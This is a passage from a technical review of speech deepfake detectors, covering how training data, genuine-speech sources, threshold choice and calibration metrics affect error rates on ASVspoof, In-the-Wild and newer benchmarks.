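If a detector trained on the new corpus still does badly there, the corpus is hard. If it does well, the corpus was only different from the 2019 training data. The team tested four detectors, five times each, after trimming the silence from both ends of every file. The table gives the average results in percentage points. (The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

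| Detector | 2021 calls: hardness | 2021 calls: difference | 2021 DF: hardness | 2021 DF: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 7.2 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| RawNet2 | −0.6 | 15.9 | −2.2 | 20.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| Whisper-DF | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

Almost all of the loss comes from difference, not hardness. The method can detect hardness when it is present. When the team cut the 2019 test utterances to a quarter of a second, RawNet2's EER rose by 33.4 points, 30.4 of them from hardness. The length of the silence at the ends cannot explain the large difference on DF, because the team had removed that silence.

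The design favours a low hardness figure, though. Müller and colleagues split each corpus at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, instead of using the official partitions. The same generators, and very probably the same speakers, therefore appear in both parts. The DF set also contains the same source audio under several kinds of compression, so copies of one sentence may appear in both parts. A low "new→new" EER shows that a program can detect the fakes after training on others from the same generators, but a bank would have no such examples from a newly released generator.

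The split also does not show which class is different. Müller and colleagues attribute the DF result to new attacks with different characteristics, but the genuine speech in DF was new as well, and the pairing table suggests that the genuine speech matters. Their results on the 2021 calls are another reason to doubt their interpretation, because those calls have the same generators and speakers as the 2019 evaluation partition and the difference was still 10 to 16 points. The evidence that the 2021 data are different is much stronger than the evidence that they are harder, and much of the difference lies in the genuine recordings.

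### Nine sources of genuine speech against 164 generators

The pairing table covers three sources of genuine speech, and all its fakes date from 2020 or earlier. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nine sources and 164 generators. It computed a separate EER for each of the 1,476 pairings, so that a generator with many files could not dominate the result. All three detectors build on XLS-R. Two were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and the third, Wav2Vec-SCL, was also trained on resynthesised speech. The table shows their average EERs over all generators, in percent, for eight of the nine sources.

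| Genuine speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer | Wav2Vec-TCM | Wav2Vec-SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Acted emotions | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Interviews, FakeAVCeleb | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Interviews, AV-Deepfake1M | 22 | 15 | 12 |

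Each row uses the same fakes, so the rise from 1% to as much as 22% comes entirely from the genuine speech. The only source with an EER of 1% also supplied the detectors' genuine training speech. Audiobooks are clean read speech too, but their EER is three to five times as high. Pretraining on many kinds of recordings therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kwok and colleagues attribute the interview results to fast speech and noisy public places.

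These averages understate the effect of the generator because most of the generators are old: 123 of the 164 come from the 2019 LA and 2021 DF corpora. Each detector's EER against its most difficult generator was between 31% and 45%, even when the genuine speech was familiar VCTK speech.

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, regrouped the same results for Wav2Vec-SCL by the year the fakes came out. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024 in nearly every kind of genuine speech. Meetings, interviews and social media were affected most, and read speech least. This is the best evidence here that newer fakes add errors. It does not show that they are harder in Müller and colleagues' sense, since nobody retrained the detector on them. The 2024 group also contains unusual material, including codec-resynthesised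 speech and utterances that are only partly fake, so the differences between years reflect more than better synthesis.

A cleaner comparison would give every genuine corpus its own matching fakes. *AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for speech from public figures, volunteers, the US Congress and audiobooks. Each genuine clip has counterparts from the same 21 synthesis systems, so a researcher can change the genuine source or the system and hold the other fixed. Existing detectors struggled with both unfamiliar synthesis systems and unfamiliar human speech.

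### Training on more kinds of genuine speech

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) tested whether detectors generalize better when their training data comes from more sources. They took 10,000 genuine utterances from each of eight speech datasets and made 40,000 fakes per dataset with the same four generators. They then trained detectors on different numbers of datasets and tested them on ten outside corpora. Adding datasets consistently lowered the average EER. With the total amount of training material held constant, a detector trained on an eighth of each dataset did better than one trained on all of a single dataset. Adding generators had a less consistent effect on the EER but improved accuracy at a fixed threshold. Because each dataset also supplied the speech or text for its fakes, adding a dataset changed the fakes as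 well as the genuine speech.

*A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. A detector trained on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof corpora, which have over 100 generators but few genuine sources, mostly erred by flagging genuine internet recordings as fake. One trained on ASVspoof 5 data, which has varied genuine speakers but fewer generators, mostly missed fakes. The corpora differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the controlled experiment. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector whose training data includes extra corpora of purely genuine speech, added because real speech from unfamiliar conditions can look fake.

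Berisha and colleagues doubt that collecting more data can solve the problem, because the number of possible combinations of device, room, codec, language and speaking style grows faster than the number of recordings. Their argument is strongest if a detector needs examples of every combination. The experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that it does not, since adding a few sources to the training data lowered errors on corpora that were not in it.

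In their larger experiments, the benefit was also uneven. A detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone had an EER of 0.26% on that corpus and between 0.14% and 29.63% on nine others. Training on balanced mixtures of many datasets lowered the average EER across all ten from 12.06% to below 3%, except in one very small mixture. On CFAD, a Chinese corpus, the EER stayed between 13.00% and 15.27% with every balanced mixture. CFAD may be hard in itself, or it may just differ from the data in the mixtures. Training a detector on CFAD would help to distinguish these explanations.

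## How the choice of threshold hides errors

Evaluators choose the threshold for the equal error rate (EER) after the detector has scored the test set, using the set's labels. "Minimum" costs are found the same way. For the t-DCF figures of the 2019 competition, Nautsch and colleagues varied each detector's threshold until the cost was lowest. This is impossible for a deployed detector, because nobody labels its calls. When unfamiliar speech lowers its scores, its threshold does not change, and its error rate can be several times the EER.

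### Two codecs with the same false rejections

Suppose that bona fide scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2, spoofed scores follow one with mean −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, 2.3% of each class's scores fall on the wrong side, so the EER is 2.3%. If a codec then lowers every score by 1.5, the two error rates are equal at a threshold of −1.5, and the EER is still 2.3%. But an operator who left the threshold at 0 would reject 31% of genuine callers.

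A different codec might lower only the genuine scores. The table compares the two, with error rates in percent.

| Speech | Bona fide mean | Spoofed mean | EER | False rejection at 0 | False acceptance at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | −2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Codec lowers all scores | 0.5 | −3.5 | 2.3 | 30.9 | 0.02 |
| Codec lowers bona fide scores only | 0.5 | −2 | 10.6 | 30.9 | 2.3 |

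At the old threshold, the system rejects the same share of genuine callers with both codecs. If a codec has lowered all scores by the same amount, moving the threshold to −1.5 restores the original performance. If it has lowered only the genuine scores, more fakes now outscore genuine speech, and no threshold brings both error rates below 10.6%. The EER rises in the second case but not in the first.

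### Pooled and separate conditions

Drift does affect the EER when an evaluator pools several conditions, because the same threshold then applies to all of them. If half the calls in the example are clean and half have passed through the codec that lowers all scores, the two error rates are equal at a threshold of −0.75. At that threshold, the detector rejects 0.3% of clean genuine calls and 10.6% of coded ones. The pooled EER is the average of these, 5.4%, although each condition on its own still has an EER of 2.3%.

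If one threshold balanced the errors in every condition, the pooled EER would be a weighted average of the separate EERs. A pooled EER higher than all of them is therefore a sign that the balancing threshold shifts between conditions. AASIST with its original first layer and RawBoost augmentation had such a pooled EER on the ASVspoof 2021 calls.

The evidence is less clear for the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, its EER was 3.60% overall, between 2.88% and 3.49% on ten of the codec conditions, and 4.48% on the eleventh. Drift between codecs may have raised the overall EER, but the hardest condition alone may also have done so.

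Pooling over attacks has a different effect, because every attack is compared with the same genuine speech. The pooled EER therefore always lies between the lowest and highest EERs for the individual attacks, so it can hide a dangerous attack. The same detector's EER was 0.48% on its easiest attack and 7.74% on its hardest, A28, which uses the pretrained voice-cloning system YourTTS.

Nautsch and colleagues also reported each entry's t-DCF on its worst attack. T45 had the best single detector in the 2019 logical access (LA) competition, with a t-DCF of 0.1562 overall and 0.9905 on A17. Even the worst-attack figure is optimistic in one respect, because the evaluator chooses the best threshold for that attack, while an operator would have to use one threshold for all attacks without knowing which to expect.

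### Thresholds frozen in advance

Two studies from 2026 set a threshold on 2019 speech and applied it unchanged to other audio. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* used the released combination of XLS-R and AASIST and set the threshold where its two error rates were equal on the 2019 evaluation speech. It then tested the detector on In-the-Wild and on 30,592 utterances from the 2021 deepfake (DF) set. *When Normality Shifts*, from November, used the detector that models only genuine speech and set the threshold so that 99% of the genuine utterances in the 2019 development partition passed.

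| Detector | Test speech | EER | False rejection at the frozen threshold | False acceptance at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R with AASIST | 2019 LA, sample | 0.21 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 2021 DF, sample | 7.92 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | In-the-Wild | 11.18 | 78.7 | 0.3 |
| Genuine speech only | 2019 LA | 8.45 | 0.61 | 39.9 |
| Genuine speech only | 2021 DF | 22.12 | 20.23 | 25.2 |

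On In-the-Wild, XLS-R with AASIST rejected about 15,700 of the 19,963 genuine recordings and accepted about 35 of the 11,816 fakes. Its EER of 11.18% does not show this imbalance. The half total error rate (the average of the two error rates) was 39.5%. It would have been 11.2% with a threshold chosen using the labels, so roughly 28 of the 39.5 points come from the threshold and 11 from ranking. On the DF sample, the half total error rate was 17.1%, with about nine points from the threshold and eight from ranking.

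The exact threshold chosen on the 2019 speech matters little here. The sample has only 3,300 genuine utterances, so an EER of 0.21% means that about seven of them were rejected, and the two error rates are equal at any threshold from 4.97 to 5.44. The study used 4.97, at which the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine In-the-Wild recordings. At 5.44 it would have rejected 80.2%.

Resetting the threshold is not enough to fix the detector that models genuine speech. *When Normality Shifts* used labels to find the threshold that rejects 1% of the genuine speech in the DF set. At that threshold the detector caught only about 1.5% of the fakes, compared with 69% on the 2019 evaluation speech at the same false rejection rate. Its scores barely separated fakes from genuine speech in the range that matters to an operator who can tolerate few false rejections.

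The EER of 22.12% understates that failure because it measures errors at only one threshold. If the scores had followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as in the worked example, a detector with this EER would have caught about 21% of fakes at 1% false rejection. A second detector in the study, which used the same pretrained network but was also trained on fakes, had an EER of 14.94% on the DF set and caught 16% of the fakes at the same false rejection rate.

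The study also tried a threshold that balanced the errors on the 2019 development data, which includes fakes. At this threshold, the detector that models genuine speech rejected 9.1% of genuine speech in the 2019 evaluation partition and 49.9% in the DF set. Using labelled fakes from 2019 to choose the threshold therefore did not prevent this increase.

### Adjusting the threshold without labels

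An operator can adjust to the scores of incoming calls without knowing which calls are fake. Many such corrections apply an increasing function g to every score. Since g(s) > g(τ) exactly when s > τ, every threshold on the new scale accepts the same utterances as some threshold on the old one. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* uses this argument to prove that no such correction can change the EER. In its tests of three of these corrections on In-the-Wild, the EER was 11.18% each time, while false rejections at the transferred threshold ranged from 47.3% to 93.2%.

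The most successful correction treats the top quarter of incoming scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and places the boundary between them. It reduced false rejections on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%, while false acceptances rose only from 0.3% to 1.5%. But 96% of the DF sample is fake, so the top quarter consisted mostly of fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every utterance.

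Another correction subtracts the mean of all the incoming scores and divides by their standard deviation. It increased false rejections on In-the-Wild to 89.9%, probably because 63% of that collection is genuine, compared with about 10% of the 2019 sample. The larger share of genuine speech raises the mean, so each genuine recording's score is less far above it.

*When Normality Shifts* measured how many fakes a method that sets its threshold from incoming speech can tolerate in that speech. One rule sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1% of incoming utterances. On 2019 data, this rule caught 70.7% of fakes when the threshold was set on speech without fakes, but only 17.2% when 5% of that speech was fake, because the fakes filled the top 1%. A second rule relies on the median, which a few outliers hardly move. It caught 62.3% of fakes when 5% of the speech was fake, 57.1% at 10%,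 and 4.7% at 50%. The second rule looks usable for a bank with few fakes among its calls, as long as the detector still ranks fakes as more unusual than real speech. On the DF set, where that ranking had failed, both rules brought false rejections back to about 1% but caught almost no fakes.

A threshold can also fail when the attack changes. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of how detectors treat male and female voices, reports false rejection rates above 70% when thresholds were tuned on one attack and tested on another. The gap in EER between men and women stayed at 1.317 percentage points under six ways of setting thresholds, including one with full access to the test labels.

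### When fakes are rare

The share of alarms that are false depends on π, the share of fakes among the calls:

(1 − π)·FR ÷ [(1 − π)·FR + π·(1 − FA)]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are fake. If a detector misses 1% of the fakes and flags 1% of the genuine calls, half of its alarms are false. The released AASIST has an EER of 17.39% on the 2021 calls. At that error rate, a detector flags about 83 fakes and 1,722 genuine calls, so 95% of its alarms are false. Drift has a similar effect. In the worked example, the codec lowers all scores while the threshold stays at 0, and the detector flags all 100 fakes and about 3,050 genuine calls.

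For this reason, the threshold where the two error rates are equal is seldom a sensible one to use. On clean speech, the detector in the worked example has an EER of 2.3%, whichever threshold is chosen. At a threshold of 0, it flags about 98 fakes and 225 genuine calls. At −1, it flags 84 fakes and 13 genuine calls. Most banks would probably prefer to miss 14 more fakes and spare over 200 customers a false alarm, though that depends on what a successful fraud costs.

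### Costs that include the threshold

ASVspoof 5 made a cost with explicit assumptions its main measure for stand-alone detectors. In their 2024 paper on the competition, Wang and colleagues define it as

DCF(τ) = β·FR(τ) + FA(τ), where β = (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false acceptance) · (1 − π) ÷ π

The organisers set the costs at 1 and 10 and π at 5%, which makes β equal to 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The organisers ranked entries by the minimum cost, minDCF, which uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test set. The actual cost, actDCF, uses the threshold −ln β, about −0.64, which depends only on β.

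The fixed threshold makes sense only if the score is a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times as probable the audio is if it is genuine as if it is fake. The operator then rejects a call only when the audio is at least 1.9 times as probable if it is fake as if it is genuine. In the worked example, a raw score of x corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 4x, so the raw-score threshold is −0.16. On clean speech, the actual and minimum costs are both 0.06. After the codec lowers all scores by 1.5, the minimum cost stays at 0.06 but the actual cost rises to 0.48.

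Another measure, Cllr, covers all thresholds at once by averaging a penalty in bits. The penalty is log₂(1 + e^(−s)) for a genuine utterance with a log-likelihood ratio s, and log₂(1 + e^s) for a fake. Cllr is the mean of the two classes' average penalties. The penalty for a genuine utterance is 0.03 bits at s = 4, 1 bit at s = 0 and 5.8 bits at s = −4, so confident mistakes dominate the average. A detector that always outputs 0 has a Cllr of 1.

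The table shows four ASVspoof 5 entries. In the open condition, teams could use outside data and pretrained networks.

| Entry | Condition | EER (%) | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | open | 2.59 | 0.0750 | 1.0000 | 0.7923 |
| T27 | open | 3.42 | 0.0937 | 0.1375 | 0.1927 |
| T32 | closed | 8.61 | 0.2436 | 0.9956 | 0.9458 |
| T24 | closed | 10.43 | 0.2975 | 0.2976 | 0.4182 |

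T45 and T32 won their conditions, but at the fixed threshold they were no better, or hardly better, than a detector that accepts everything. Wang and colleagues explain that many top systems gave scores between 0 and 1 instead of log-likelihood ratios, so all their scores were above the threshold of −0.64. Fourteen of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of exactly 1.0000. These results are due more to the rules than to the detectors, since the organisers only encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios, and rescaling the scores could not have improved a team's rank.

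Converting scores into log-likelihood ratios requires labelled data, and the conversion may not carry over to other speech. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit paper, fitted the conversion on the ASVspoof 5 development set. For a detector with a pretrained front end, this reduced the actual cost from 0.417 to 0.224 on the evaluation set and from 0.121 to 0.047 on the development set. The 0.047 is optimistic because the conversion was fitted to the same data. The evaluation set contains new attacks, whose scores may both shift and be harder to separate from those of genuine speech, and the two effects cannot be distinguished from the actual cost alone.

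The EER and the actual cost can also move in opposite directions. In *QBFF*, Firc, Innan and colleagues (2026) replaced one small layer of a detector with a simulated quantum circuit. In one variant of the detector, the EER improved slightly on both ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild, while the actual cost and Cllr got worse on both.

### A high EER does not mean poor calibration

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the actual proportions of genuine recordings. Firc and colleagues explain that, among recordings a detector rates as 90% likely to be genuine, about 90% should be genuine. Calibration is separate from how well the scores rank genuine recordings above fake ones. If half of all recordings are fake, a program that rates every recording as 50% likely to be genuine is perfectly calibrated, but its EER is 50%.

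A high EER therefore does not imply poor calibration. T24's EER was four times T45's, but its actual and minimum costs differed by only 0.0001, so its scores were almost perfectly placed for that threshold. T45 ranked trials much better, and a simple rescaling could have brought its actual cost close to 0.075, while T24's could not have gone below 0.2975 with any rescaling.

In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), the best combination of detectors had an EER of 19.76% on ASVspoof 2019 and a Cllr of 0.638. That Cllr is lower than T45's, but the test sets differ, so it does not show which system is better. Cllr also falls when a system separates real from fake speech better, so it does not measure calibration alone. The difference between the actual and minimum costs comes closer to isolating calibration, but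 only at one threshold.

Detectors with nearly the same EER can also differ in the quality of their scores. Ye and colleagues list two on ASVspoof 5 with EERs of 6.08% and 6.13%. The first has a Cllr of 0.9587 and the second 0.7912, so the detector with the slightly lower EER gives less trustworthy scores.

### The case for the EER

An advantage of the EER is that it requires no assumptions about how serious each type of error is or what share of recordings is fake. Nautsch and colleagues kept it in 2019 as a "parameter-free" secondary measure, and *DetectZoo* classes it as threshold-independent. At the EER threshold, the overall error rate is also the same whatever the share of fakes, π, because π·EER + (1 − π)·EER = EER.

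A detector's rating can depend on how the cost function weights its errors. ASVspoof 5 and *When Normality Shifts* both assume that 5% of clips are fake, but ASVspoof 5 weights accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine speaker, and *When Normality Shifts* does the reverse. One percentage point of false rejections therefore adds as much to the cost as 1.9 points of false acceptances under ASVspoof 5, and as much as 190 points under *When Normality Shifts*. With the weights from *When Normality Shifts*, the detector that models genuine speech has a minimum cost of 0.90 on the 2019 evaluation speech and about 1.0 on the DF set, on a scale where a useless detector has a cost of 1. A newsroom that wants to flag every suspicious clip for a human to check would reasonably weight the errors differently, and might find the same detector useful.

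The EER is thus a fair way to compare how well two detectors rank the same recordings when nobody knows where the detectors will be used, but it cannot predict how many callers a bank will turn away. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* recommends also reporting the two error rates at a threshold carried over from the training domain. The study tested only one detector, and a bank might carry over a more lenient threshold than the EER point. A more lenient threshold would have rejected fewer genuine speakers and accepted more fakes.

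## Error rates on internet audio and newer benchmarks

Detectors trained only on ASVspoof 2019 now reach an equal error rate (EER) of about 5% on In-the-Wild, the best-known collection of internet audio. Their EER is 11% or more on ASVspoof 5, and one had an EER close to 50% on a recent collection from social media. Detectors trained on broader data have reached EERs below 1% on ASVspoof 5 and about 11% on the social media recordings. How much the ASVspoof 2019 error rate understates error on other audio therefore depends heavily on the detector's other training data.

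### In-the-Wild and the detectors of 2022

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) introduced In-the-Wild, a dataset of 37.9 hours of English speech by 58 politicians and celebrities. The 17.2 hours of fakes come from 219 video and audio files openly presented as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading Star Wars, so there is little doubt about their labels. The researchers searched by hand for genuine podcasts and speeches by the same people, with similar background noise, emotion and length. The clips last 4.3 seconds on average.

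Audio openly presented as fake is easy to label, but its makers had no reason to hide the traces of the generator. A fraudster might add noise or compress the file to hide them.

The team trained each of twelve detector designs three times on the 2019 training and development partitions, and varied the input format and length. The table gives average EERs in percent for some of the combinations.

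| Detector | Input | 2019 LA evaluation | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | whole waveform | 1.23 | 37.15 |
| RawPC | whole waveform | 3.09 | 45.72 |
| RawNet2 | whole waveform | 3.15 | 37.82 |
| RawNet2 | four seconds of waveform | 4.35 | 33.94 |
| LCNN | whole constant-Q spectrogram | 6.35 | 65.56 |
| Transformer | whole constant-Q spectrogram | 7.50 | 43.78 |
| CRNNSpoof | whole waveform | 15.66 | 44.50 |
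| LCNN | four seconds of log spectrogram | 22.27 | 91.11 |

None of the combinations got an EER below 33.9% on In-the-Wild. The LCNN in the last row separated the two classes quite well but in the wrong direction, so reversing its decisions would have given an EER of 8.89%. The silence at the start of the files may have contributed, since that cue is reversed in In-the-Wild.

The team then retrained the best of these detectors, RawNet2 with four-second inputs, on all three partitions of the 2019 corpus. This added 67 speakers and eleven generators to its training data, but its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1%, almost the same as before. The added speech came from the same chamber and the same kind of reading, so little of it resembled a podcast.

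### What training on 2019 speech achieves now

The five detectors in this table build on XLS-R or a similar pretrained network. Apart from that pretraining, they were trained only on ASVspoof 2019 LA. Figures are EERs in percent.

| Detector | How it uses the pretrained network | 2019 LA evaluation | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | fine-tunes all of it | 0.10 | 4.78 |
| BreathNet | fine-tunes it, with a guide to breathing sounds | 0.23 | 4.70 |
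| MLDG-LoRA | trains small added layers | 0.54 | 6.81 |
| Four-layer detector | leaves it unchanged, reads four layers | 3.22 | 4.94 |
| Xiao and Vu | leaves it unchanged, reads 25 layers | 5.27 | 6.90 |

Error rates on In-the-Wild are about a seventh of what they were in 2022. BreathNet, by Ye and colleagues, marks the frames that contain breaths and gives them extra weight during training, because speech generators tend to imitate breaths badly.

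The four-layer detector comes from *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*. Its EER of 3.22% on the 2019 evaluation partition is 32 times that of Tran and colleagues' system, but on In-the-Wild the two systems are 0.16 percentage points apart. It also had EERs of 1.08% on FakeAVCeleb, 3.23% on the 2021 deepfake set and 3.76% on WaveFake, so its 2019 result predicted its error rates on several other collections fairly well. The comparison makes the detector look somewhat better than it is, because its four layers were chosen by testing every layer on the same collections.

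Good results on In-the-Wild do not guarantee good results on later internet audio. ML-ITW is a newer collection of 24,529 recordings of 180 public figures, taken from seven social platforms in 14 languages. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 49.40% on ML-ITW for a combination of the pretrained model XLS-R and AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019. The released version of that combination has an EER of about 11% on In-the-Wild. ML-ITW differs from In-the-Wild in language, platform compression, added music and its largely commercial generators, and one EER is not enough to tell which of these differences matters most.

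### Does the ranking on 2019 LA hold elsewhere?

Testing this requires running many detectors on the same collections. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) does so with a public leaderboard of 14 test sets, 12 open detectors and three commercial ones. Eleven of the open detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives EERs in percent for seven of these eleven and for the three commercial detectors. The last column averages the 13 test sets other than 2019 LA.

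| Detector | 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Average of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nes2NetX | 0.12 | 7.75 | 22.05 | 17.3 |
| TCM | 0.18 | 7.79 | 18.85 | 17.0 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 0.22 | 11.19 | 16.24 | 19.4 |
| XLS-R with SLS | 0.23 | 7.45 | 18.76 | 14.9 |
| XLSR-Mamba | 0.42 | 6.70 | 14.40 | 15.3 |
| AASIST | 0.82 | 43.00 | 35.53 | 37.1 |
| RawNet2 | 4.59 | 49.00 | 40.67 | 38.1 |
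| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39 | 1.26 | 9.92 | 3.3 |
| Syntra (commercial) | 1.48 | 3.97 | 15.96 | 6.1 |
| Resemble (commercial) | 1.32 | 3.94 | 16.29 | 11.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the eleven detectors trained on 2019 speech, the correlation between the ranking on 2019 LA and the ranking by the last column is 0.85. This overstates how well 2019 LA predicts the other ranking, because nearly all of the correlation comes from the gap between two groups of detectors. The first five in the table, which build on XLS-R, beat the other six both on 2019 LA and on average elsewhere.

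Among those five, the correlation is −0.6, and with ASVspoof 5 alone it is −0.9. The detector with the lowest error rate on 2019 LA has the highest on ASVspoof 5, and vice versa. Five detectors are too few to show that a better 2019 score makes a detector worse on other data, and their 2019 scores span only 0.30 points, so their order is partly chance. The 2019 test is useful for ruling out bad detectors, but there is no sign that it helps in choosing among good ones.

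The benchmark is also misleading about the commercial systems. Whispeak ranks behind four open detectors on 2019 LA, although its average error elsewhere is less than a quarter of theirs.

The four-layer study found the same problem at the development stage. Four variants that used badly chosen layers had EERs of 0.20% to 0.39% on the 2019 development partition, but their average EERs over five outside collections were 8.74% to 25.28%. The recommended layers gave 0.12% and 4.59%. The variant with the 25.28% average misclassified only about seven more genuine development utterances than the recommended one.

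### How the generators have changed

The builders of the 2019 generators had 200 utterances from each target speaker. Sun and colleagues describe the voice-cloning systems that have replaced those generators, which need only a few seconds of speech. A model trained in advance on many voices takes that sample and the text as input. Some of these models predict a spectrogram, and others produce the waveform directly. A third type, the codec language model, predicts the series of codebook numbers that a neural codec would transmit for the sentence, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. Codec-based systems contain no vocoder of the kind that made the 2019 fakes.

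In one study that Sun and colleagues cite, listeners judged voice clones from a commercial system to be the real speaker about 80% of the time. They were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated.

The leaderboard gives error rates on each type for detectors trained on 2019 speech. The figures are for XLS-R with SLS, which had the lowest average error rate of the eleven detectors.

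| Test set | Fakes | EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSeVoc | genuine speech passed through six neural vocoders | 1.72 |
| DFADD | text-to-speech that builds speech up step by step from noise | 7.54 |
| SONAR | recent end-to-end text-to-speech | 24.72 |
| CodecFake | genuine speech passed through neural codecs | 33.43 |

The detector does well on vocoders, which were in its training data, and badly on codecs, which were not. The CodecFake result depends partly on how fake speech is defined, because some other collections label genuine speech that has passed through a codec as bona fide. The four test sets also contain different genuine speech, so the table does not show how much of the difference in results comes from the generator and how much from the recordings.

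*Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShiftySpeech, a corpus of more than 3,000 hours of synthetic speech. To make most of it, the team passed genuine recordings from seven domains, including audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, through 12 vocoders. Each of these fakes has the same speaker, words and timing as its original, so a detector cannot use the length of the silence to tell them apart. Researchers can also vary either the vocoder or the recordings while keeping the other fixed.

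Seven detectors of the same design, XLS-R with AASIST, were each trained on one woman's read speech and copies of it made with a different vocoder. Averaged over these detectors and six of the test domains, the EER was 7.05% on fakes from Parallel WaveGAN, a 2020 vocoder, and 34.64% on fakes from BigVGAN, published in 2022. The source of the recordings mattered about as much as the vocoder. The best detector, trained on HiFi-GAN fakes, had an EER of 1.22% on Japanese read speech and 17.17% on YouTube audio.

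Newer vocoders are not steadily harder to detect. Garg and colleagues also trained detectors on all vocoders published up to a given year and tested them on later ones, using the Japanese recordings. The table gives EERs in percent.

| Vocoders in training | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.42 | 7.21 | 5.20 |
| 2018 to 2019 | 12.38 | 2.83 | 1.46 |
| 2018 to 2020 | 10.69 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
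| 2018 to 2021 | 8.41 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| HiFi-GAN only | 5.42 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

The 2022 column is the worst because it contains BigVGAN. The vocoders of 2023 and 2024 seem to share enough traces with older ones for a detector to catch them, at least on clean read speech. (The 2024 column rests on a single vocoder.)

Detectors did worse on complete text-to-speech systems. Garg and colleagues generated sentences in the same woman's voice with Grad-TTS, VITS and Glow-TTS. A detector trained on Grad-TTS fakes had an EER of 0.45% on other Grad-TTS fakes and 38.55% on VITS fakes. Training on VITS and testing on Grad-TTS gave 43.81%. The genuine speaker and recording conditions stayed the same, so the change of generator alone caused the failure. In the 2021 deepfake task, unfamiliar genuine speech caused most of the increase in error, but those detectors had trained on six generators instead of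 one.

When the training data included all three systems and vocoded speech, no EER exceeded 0.4%. The fakes were not hard to detect once the training data included similar speech, but a bank's detector could still miss fakes from a new generator.

### ASVspoof 5

The latest competition changed the speakers, generators and channel at the same time. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the number of utterances in each partition, and *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists the attack types.

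| Partition | Bona fide | Spoofed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18,797 | 163,560 | eight text-to-speech |
| Development | 31,334 | 109,616 | five text-to-speech, three voice conversion |
| Evaluation | 138,688 | 542,086 | sixteen, including adversarial ones |

The training speech comes from 400 people and the evaluation speech from 737 others (*Why Do You Say It Like That?*, 2026). Much of the evaluation speech, genuine and fake, has also passed through a codec or a real device. The next table gives EERs on the evaluation partition.

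| Detector | Training data | EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 35.53 |
| AASIST, the organisers' baseline | ASVspoof 5 | 29.12 |
| XLSR-Mamba | ASVspoof 2019 | 14.40 |
| Four-layer detector | ASVspoof 2019 | 11.03 |
| BreathNet | ASVspoof 5 | 4.94 |
| T45, best competition entry | unrestricted | 2.59 |

Training on matching data barely lowered the error rate of AASIST, which has only 0.3 million parameters and no pretraining. XLSR-Mamba, trained on non-matching data, had half AASIST's error rate. Combining a pretrained network with matching data brings the EER under 5%.

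The four-layer detector's EER was 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development partition and 11.03% on the evaluation partition. The evaluation partition adds adversarial attacks, other generators and codec-processed speech, and any of these could have caused the increase. The study attributes it to the adversarial attacks, on the mistaken assumption that the two partitions otherwise share their attacks. An EER for each attack without codecs would help to separate these causes.

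Even the evaluation partition is milder than some real conditions. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated room echo to it, the EERs of three good open detectors rose by about half.

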